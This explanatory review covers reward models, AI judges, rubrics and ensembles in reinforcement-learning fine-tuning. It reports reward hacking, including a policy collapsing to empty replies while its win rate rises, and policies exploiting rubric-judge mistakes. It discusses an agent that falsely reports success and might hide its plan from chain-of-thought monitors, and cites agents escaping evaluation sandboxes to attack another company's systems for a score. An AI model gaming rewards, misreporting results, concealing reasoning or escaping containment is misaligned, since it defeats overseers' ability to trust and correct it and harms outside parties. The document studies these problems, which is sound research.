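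When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, random pairs gave all three policies higher win rates than selected pairs did, but selected pairs did more to improve accuracy on general benchmarks.

The most extreme case was a Gemma-2B policy tuned with Beaver, a reward model that Oh and colleagues chose for its focus on safety. The policy's average response shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 training steps and to 4 after 300. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the policy's win rate was above 70 per cent, which made the training look successful. Anyone who read a few responses would have noticed the failure.

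The results of studies that compare evaluators also depend on the judge they use. Frick and colleagues used human votes to judge the tuned models, rather than the evaluators that trained them. Razin and colleagues used the same model, ArmoRM, to label their training pairs and measure the results. A version of ArmoRM that Frick and colleagues tested matched users' preferences on only 61 per cent of pairs for hard prompts. The experiments by Razin and colleagues therefore show what raises ArmoRM's score, which may not be what people prefer.

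### What remains of the bottleneck argument

The choice of evaluator still matters. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, the base model, prompts and tuning method stayed the same, but the Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216 depending on the reward model. On Arena's Elo scale, the top model would win about 56 per cent of votes against the bottom one. Tuning with the best reward model closed about three-quarters of the gap between the untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the 70-billion-parameter version.

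The results weaken the idea that a more accurate evaluator always raises the limit on tuning. Average accuracy counts every pair equally, but tuning depends most on the responses the policy writes now and those it moves towards. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted tuning results slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. With only nine reward models, the improvement is too small to be conclusive, but it fits the evidence that heavy optimisation exposes an evaluator's worst errors.

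Reward variance mainly affects how fast a policy improves. Without a KL penalty, unlimited training with evaluator A would eventually lead to the warm reply, despite the small gaps between its scores. But developers have limited computing budgets and often stop early to avoid overoptimisation, so an evaluator that makes the policy improve slowly can limit the result even if it never makes a mistake.

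A developer choosing a reward model should therefore test it on fresh responses from the policy to be tuned, and check both the order of its scores and the gaps between them. A short tuning run, graded by people or by checks not used in training, would reveal problems that these tests miss. Malik and colleagues also recommend using the recipe behind a benchmark's top model to train a new reward model for the developer's own set-up, rather than simply downloading the top model.

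## Evaluator designs meant to raise the limit

If no existing evaluator suits the policy, a developer can change how the evaluator works. Some designs make its judgements more reliable, and others let it judge qualities or responses it would otherwise miss. The most informative experiments keep the starting model, prompts and tuning algorithm fixed and change only the evaluator, so any difference in the result comes from the evaluator.

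### Automatic checks of answers

A program that compares a response with a stored answer, or runs code against tests, is more reliable than a judge because it applies the same rule every time and a confident tone doesn't change the result. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* includes a control run that used the same tuning method with an oracle reward. This run is evidence that correct labels prevent the inflated scores that an AI judge produced.

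*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that the method needs a ground truth to check against, which most essays and medical advice lack. Even when a task has a ground truth, the program usually reads only the final answer. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with four options. It reasons its way to the right option in 20 per cent of its responses and guesses in the rest. A quarter of the guesses are right, so 40 per cent of all responses earn the reward, and half of those contain no valid reasoning.

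Tuning still favours valid reasoning on average, because valid reasoning earns the reward every time and a guess earns it only a quarter of the time. But tuning reinforces a lucky guess, and whatever argument the model made up to support it, as strongly as a sound solution. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists fabricated reasoning and tool misuse among the habits that such narrow rewards encourage.

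A capable agent may also target the scoring system. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environments of an internal evaluation in July 2026. They attacked the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, in pursuit of the evaluation's score.

Better results after tuning with automatic checks don't prove that accurate checking caused them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) cites work in which models improved substantially on automatically checked tasks even with spurious rewards. In such cases, tuning may mostly bring out abilities the base model already had, and the evaluator doesn't limit the result.

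### Judging each step

An answer check ignores the intermediate steps, so a ten-step solution with one mistake in step four gets the same zero as a solution that is wrong throughout. A process reward model scores each step, so tuning can reinforce the first three steps and discourage the fourth.

In the best-known test, from 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used two kinds of reward model to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each mathematics problem. The model trained on labels for each step picked a correct solution 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the one trained on final answers. The two models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that held the data fixed. Neither experiment tuned the policy, so the results show that step labels improve selection, but not whether a reward model trained on them would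 withstand heavy optimisation.

The labels were expensive. People marked about 800,000 steps in roughly 75,000 solutions, or about 11 per solution, whereas a program can check a final answer almost for free. A cheaper method estimates whether a step is sound by having a model continue from it several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. With ten steps and eight continuations from each, this takes 80 extra completions per solution. It also makes mistakes on hard problems. If the model reaches the right answer only 10 per cent of the time after a sound step, all eight continuations fail 43 per cent of the time, and the method then marks the step as wrong.

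A process reward model is also a learned evaluator, so the policy can exploit its errors, which it can't do when its answer is compared with a stored one. DeepSeek gave this as one reason for not using a process reward model to train R1.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in a chain of thought before they answer, and an evaluator could judge this text step by step. However, OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it withholds the chain of thought from its automated graders during reinforcement learning.

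*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why training might reward a model only for its outputs. The model then learns to keep signs of bad intent out of its outputs, but has no such incentive for its chain of thought. A separate monitor can read the chain of thought and flag or block a harmful action.

The agent from the earlier example, whose software installation fails, might write in its chain of thought that the installation failed and that it will report success anyway. A grader that read this could penalise the false report. But the agent could avoid the penalty either by reporting failures honestly or by still reporting success and leaving its plan out of the chain of thought, and the grader would give both the same reward. If tuning found the second option first, the grader would be no better at detecting false reports than before, and the monitor would no longer have the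 written plan as evidence.

OpenAI therefore accepts a less informed evaluator in training to keep a source of information that training doesn't distort. The restriction also rules out step-level rewards on the chain of thought, but graders can still judge any reasoning shown in the final answer.

According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule by grading chains of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* likewise reports that reinforcement learning at the frontier scales of the time did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. These results are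 reassuring about past training, but they don't show what would happen if graders put sustained pressure on the chain of thought.

### Rubrics

When no program can check the answer, developers can give an AI judge a rubric that splits the overall judgement into yes-or-no questions. Each question is easier than judging the whole answer at once, which should improve reliability, and the rubric can include qualities that the judge might otherwise overlook.

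Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. In one version of their method, an AI judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a user asks which painkiller is safe to take with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The policy writes, "Avoid ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely. Paracetamol is usually safer." The rubric below is invented, but its weights are the ones Gunjal and colleagues give their four categories.

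| Criterion | Category | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Suggests paracetamol and advises asking a pharmacist | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Explains how warfarin works | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Avoids telling the user to stop taking warfarin | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

The reply meets criteria worth 1.9 out of 2.9, so its reward is 0.66. A careless judge might also give credit for the second criterion because the reply mentions paracetamol, which would raise the reward to 0.90. The policy would then earn no extra reward for adding the advice about the pharmacist.

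A careful judge can still reward a bad answer if the rubric is incomplete. Suppose a longer reply includes the advice and the explanation but recommends twice the safe daily dose of paracetamol. It meets all four criteria, so it gets the maximum reward of 1.

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to tune Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their most successful method, the judge received the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The table compares this method with marking without a rubric, using scores on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

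| What the judge received in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Response only | 23.9% |
| Response and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Changing only what the judge received raised the score by up to 12 points, which is good evidence that the evaluator was limiting the result. Rubrics account for only part of this gain, since showing the judge a reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method was significantly better than using a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points.

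HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it favours policies that have learned to satisfy them. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is a more independent test. Tuning with rubrics improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by up to 7 per cent relative to tuning with plain marks. The corresponding improvement on HealthBench was up to 31 per cent in the main experiments.

### How policies game rubrics

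Mahmoud and colleagues tested the judge's role most directly. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B to apply the same rubrics. All other settings were identical. A panel of three more capable models from different companies then checked the judges' decisions.

The researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the criteria newly marked as met by the judge that all three panel members rejected. They also had panel models compare the tuned policy with the starting model on a seven-point scale without seeing the rubric.

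| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before tuning | 83% | 92% | 76% | 92% |
| New credits that the panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| Change in overall quality, judged without rubric | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

Before tuning, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10 per cent of all medical criteria. By the end of tuning, most of the new credit it gave the policy was undeserved. Tuning had concentrated on the judge's mistakes, as in the earlier example of 1,000 responses. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

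With everything else fixed, a better judge raised the medical policy's peak score on HealthBench and delayed its decline. The policy tuned with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one tuned with the strong judge was still improving at the end, when it reached 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted more than 53,000 undeserved credits by cause. In about a third, the judge accepted a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, as in the pharmacist example. In others, it inferred a claim the response never made, or accepted a response that was merely on the right topic. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many of these mistakes, but in almost the same proportions.

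The last row of the table shows a problem that a stronger judge didn't solve. On medical prompts, panel members who saw the rubric preferred the policy tuned with the strong judge 86 per cent of the time, while those who didn't see it preferred the starting model 78 per cent of the time. The second group found the tuned policy's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

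The likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and only 9 per cent to things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts that belong in a medical answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During tuning, the share of "contain" criteria that the policy met rose from 28 to 43 per cent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 52 to 50 per cent.

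This evidence is correlational, and each setup had only one training run. The panel members could also share a bias against long answers, though the studies of AI judges described earlier mostly found a bias toward them. If the explanation is right, developers should add criteria for errors and irrelevant material before they pay for a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as a next step but did not test it.

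Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that checks closed-form answers automatically and uses rubrics for open questions, and reports that the combination did better than either signal alone. Another system in the survey uses rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions that an answer check would accept.

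### Judges that reason before scoring

Some AI judges reason through a response before giving a verdict. This should help most when the error is hard to spot, such as a wrong sign in a calculation. The judge in *Open Rubric System* (2026) reasons about pairs of responses under an explicit set of general principles, called a meta-rubric, instead of producing a score from a learned function.

The agreement figures that Mahmoud and colleagues collected while choosing their judges give a rough idea of how much reasoning helps. GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5, which all reason before they answer, agreed with the panel on 90 to 93 per cent of criteria, compared with 76 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason first. GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest of the three reasoning models, achieved most of this gain, and GPT-5 scored only about 2 points higher. But the models also differ in size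 and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Asking a judge to explain its verdicts doesn't by itself prevent mistakes. The grading instructions asked every judge to explain each verdict, and GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, still made mistakes.

Reasoning also takes far more computation than producing a single score. If tuning uses 100 prompts and 16 responses to each, every update needs 1,600 judgements. A judge that generates 500 tokens per judgement produces 800,000 tokens per update, while a conventional reward model only has to process the responses. Mahmoud and colleagues cite the higher cost of GPT-OSS-120B as one reason developers often settle for a weaker judge such as GPT-4o-mini.

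A detailed rubric may be a cheaper way to improve a small judge. Gunjal and colleagues asked judges of different sizes to tell approved medical answers from deliberately worsened versions. Rubrics made every judge more accurate and helped the smaller ones most.

### Ensembles and panels

An ensemble combines the scores of several evaluators. How much this helps depends on how similar their errors are. If M evaluators each have errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average score has variance

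σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

If each evaluator's error has standard deviation σ = 1 and the errors are independent, averaging five evaluators' scores reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.45, and averaging 25 reduces it to 0.20. If the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is 0.5, averaging five reduces it only to 0.77, and no number of evaluators can bring it below 0.71.

Developers can also use the lowest score instead of the average. If one of five reward models overrates a response by 5 points, the average is 1 point too high, while the lowest score is unaffected. If all five overrate it by 5 points, both are 5 points too high.

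Research from 2023 and 2024 found that combining reward models helps, but only up to a point. Coste and colleagues, using a gold reward model as Gao and colleagues had done, found that cautious ways of combining reward models almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-N, and prevented it in reinforcement learning when used with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members made some of the same mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members started from separately pretrained language models than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

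Formenti and colleagues provide newer evidence on how often ensemble members agree on a mistake. They trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts and compared the models' average prediction with the verdict of an AI judge, used as the oracle. The ensemble was wrong on 24 per cent of held-out pairs overall, on 41 per cent of the tenth where the models disagreed most, and on 8 per cent of the tenth where they agreed most. The tenth with the most disagreement therefore contained only about a sixth of all the errors.

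Panels of AI judges work on the same principle. Song describes methods that pool judges from different model families, use a stronger judge to resolve disagreements, or have the judges debate and revise their verdicts. Using different families should make the judges' errors less similar, but debate can have the opposite effect if the other judges accept one judge's persuasive but mistaken argument.

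### Combining kinds of feedback

Ratings saturate and comparisons take longer to collect, so Fageot and colleagues studied whether mixing the two would give better results for the same effort. Their model combines them by treating each rating as a comparison with a neutral item.

To see why mixing ratings and comparisons could help, suppose that two items lie 5 and 6 points above the neutral level, and people give each only a thumbs up or down according to the Bradley–Terry model with κ = 1. The items get a thumbs up 99.3 and 99.8 per cent of the time, respectively. Showing the difference with 95 per cent confidence would typically take about 2,000 ratings of each item, but only about 15 direct comparisons. Ratings can therefore identify the good items with little effort, and comparisons can then rank them.

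Fageot and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated items. When they chose pairs at random and weighted accuracy on all items equally, mixing the two formats did not help. Mixing helped when they gave the most weight to accuracy on the best items and used early ratings to choose which items to compare. In the most favourable case, the correlation between estimated and true scores, weighted towards the best items, rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with a mixture. Any split that gave each format at least 10 per cent of the budget worked about equally well.

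That case used 100,000 units of effort, with a rating taking 1 unit and a comparison 8. If 10 per cent of the effort goes to comparisons, this allows 1,250 comparisons and 90,000 ratings, or 900 ratings per item, far more than any developer would collect for one response. A mixture also did best with 500 to 1,500 units, but that case assumed that people could answer on a continuous scale and that a comparison took only three times as much effort as a rating. The study used no human judgements and tuned no language model. It supports the idea of using a few well-chosen comparisons to separate the best candidates, much as Zhao and colleagues' work suggests adding a few scores to an ordering.

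Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback in their simulated control tasks: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations of good behaviour, corrections of flawed behaviour, descriptions that score a type of situation and action instead of one attempt, and comparisons of two such descriptions. Descriptions generally gave the best results and withstood noise well, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Each simulated description averaged the true reward over a cluster of similar situations, so it probably gave more stable information than people could.

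Combining all six reward models wasn't reliably better than using one. On one running task, averaging them matched the best single type, but on a walking task it did no better than the average single type. Giving less weight to uncertain models didn't solve this. In preliminary tests, a few selected types did better together than all six. The results also support the earlier finding about accuracy, since how closely a learned reward followed the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the agent performed.

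### Renewing the evaluator as the policy changes

All these designs can go out of date during tuning, because the policy starts to produce responses that the evaluator's designers didn't anticipate. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a large benefit from retraining the reward model in rounds, and rubrics can be updated similarly. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 method that adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses.

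Developers first need to know when the evaluator has stopped helping, and they can't tell from its own scores. In the experiments with a weak judge, the judge's scores kept rising until the end of training or close to it, long after the panel's scores had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no judge. They give the policy the rubric, have it write ten responses, and measure how much less probable those responses are when the policy isn't given the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being given it.

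In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in those scores. A developer can use the test to decide when to stop or renew the judge, but it can't detect a fault in the rubric because it measures only how well the policy has learned that rubric.

The next problem is choosing which responses to label. Formenti and colleagues train language models to find comparisons that the evaluator gets wrong. Identifying errors directly would require knowing people's preferences, so they look for disagreement among the five preference models in their ensemble. If the models put the chance that response A beats B at 90, 80, 70, 20 and 10 per cent, the variance of these predictions is 0.11. If all five put it at 90 per cent, the variance is zero, even if people prefer B.

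The search is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. A language model called the Leader writes a response y to prompt x. A second model, the Follower, sees y and writes an alternative y′. The Follower tries to maximise the ensemble's disagreement about the pair, and the Leader tries to minimise it:

minimise over π, maximise over ω: E[Var(x, y, y′)]

Here π is the Leader's policy and ω the Follower's. Both also have a KL penalty that keeps them near their starting models. The Follower's best policy then has the same form as the solution to the tuning objective, with disagreement in place of reward:

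ω*(y′ | x, y) = ω_ref(y′ | x, y) · exp(Var(x, y, y′)/τ) / Z(x, y)

The constant τ weights the Follower's KL penalty. The Leader shifts towards responses that leave the Follower little to exploit, which keeps the Follower from relying on one weakness in a fixed set of responses. Formenti and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their training algorithm converges to the game's unique solution.

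On new prompts, the trained models produced more disagreement than the untrained ones. The researchers flagged pairs whose variance would have put them in the top tenth for the untrained models, and 34 per cent of the trained models' pairs qualified. The oracle then judged 1,600 pairs from each source.

| | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs flagged and wrongly ordered | 9.6% | 4.4% |
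| Same, counting only clear preferences | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| All pairs wrongly ordered | 19.4% | 34.3% |

The search therefore produced more than twice as many flagged errors per pair generated. But labels usually cost more than generated text, and the result is much weaker when measured per label. Only 30 per cent of the flagged pairs from the trained models were wrong, so an annotator would have found slightly more errors by labelling the untrained models' pairs at random. If only clear preferences count, roughly 21 per cent of the trained models' flagged pairs were wrong, compared with about 26 per cent of the untrained models'.

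The search isn't designed to find the errors that tuning is most likely to exploit, because neither player tries to get a high score from the evaluator. It could still be worthwhile if it found them. Formenti and colleagues mention a related 2025 method, Adv-RM, which looks for responses on which two reward models disagree while the one under attack still gives a high reward. Those responses are closer to what an overoptimised policy would write.

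Formenti and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that correcting the errors they found makes the evaluator more robust. Their experiments used small models and an AI oracle, and they did not retrain the ensemble on the new labels. A direct test would retrain one copy of the evaluator on pairs from the search and another on the same number of randomly chosen pairs, tune the same policy with each, and have people judge the results.
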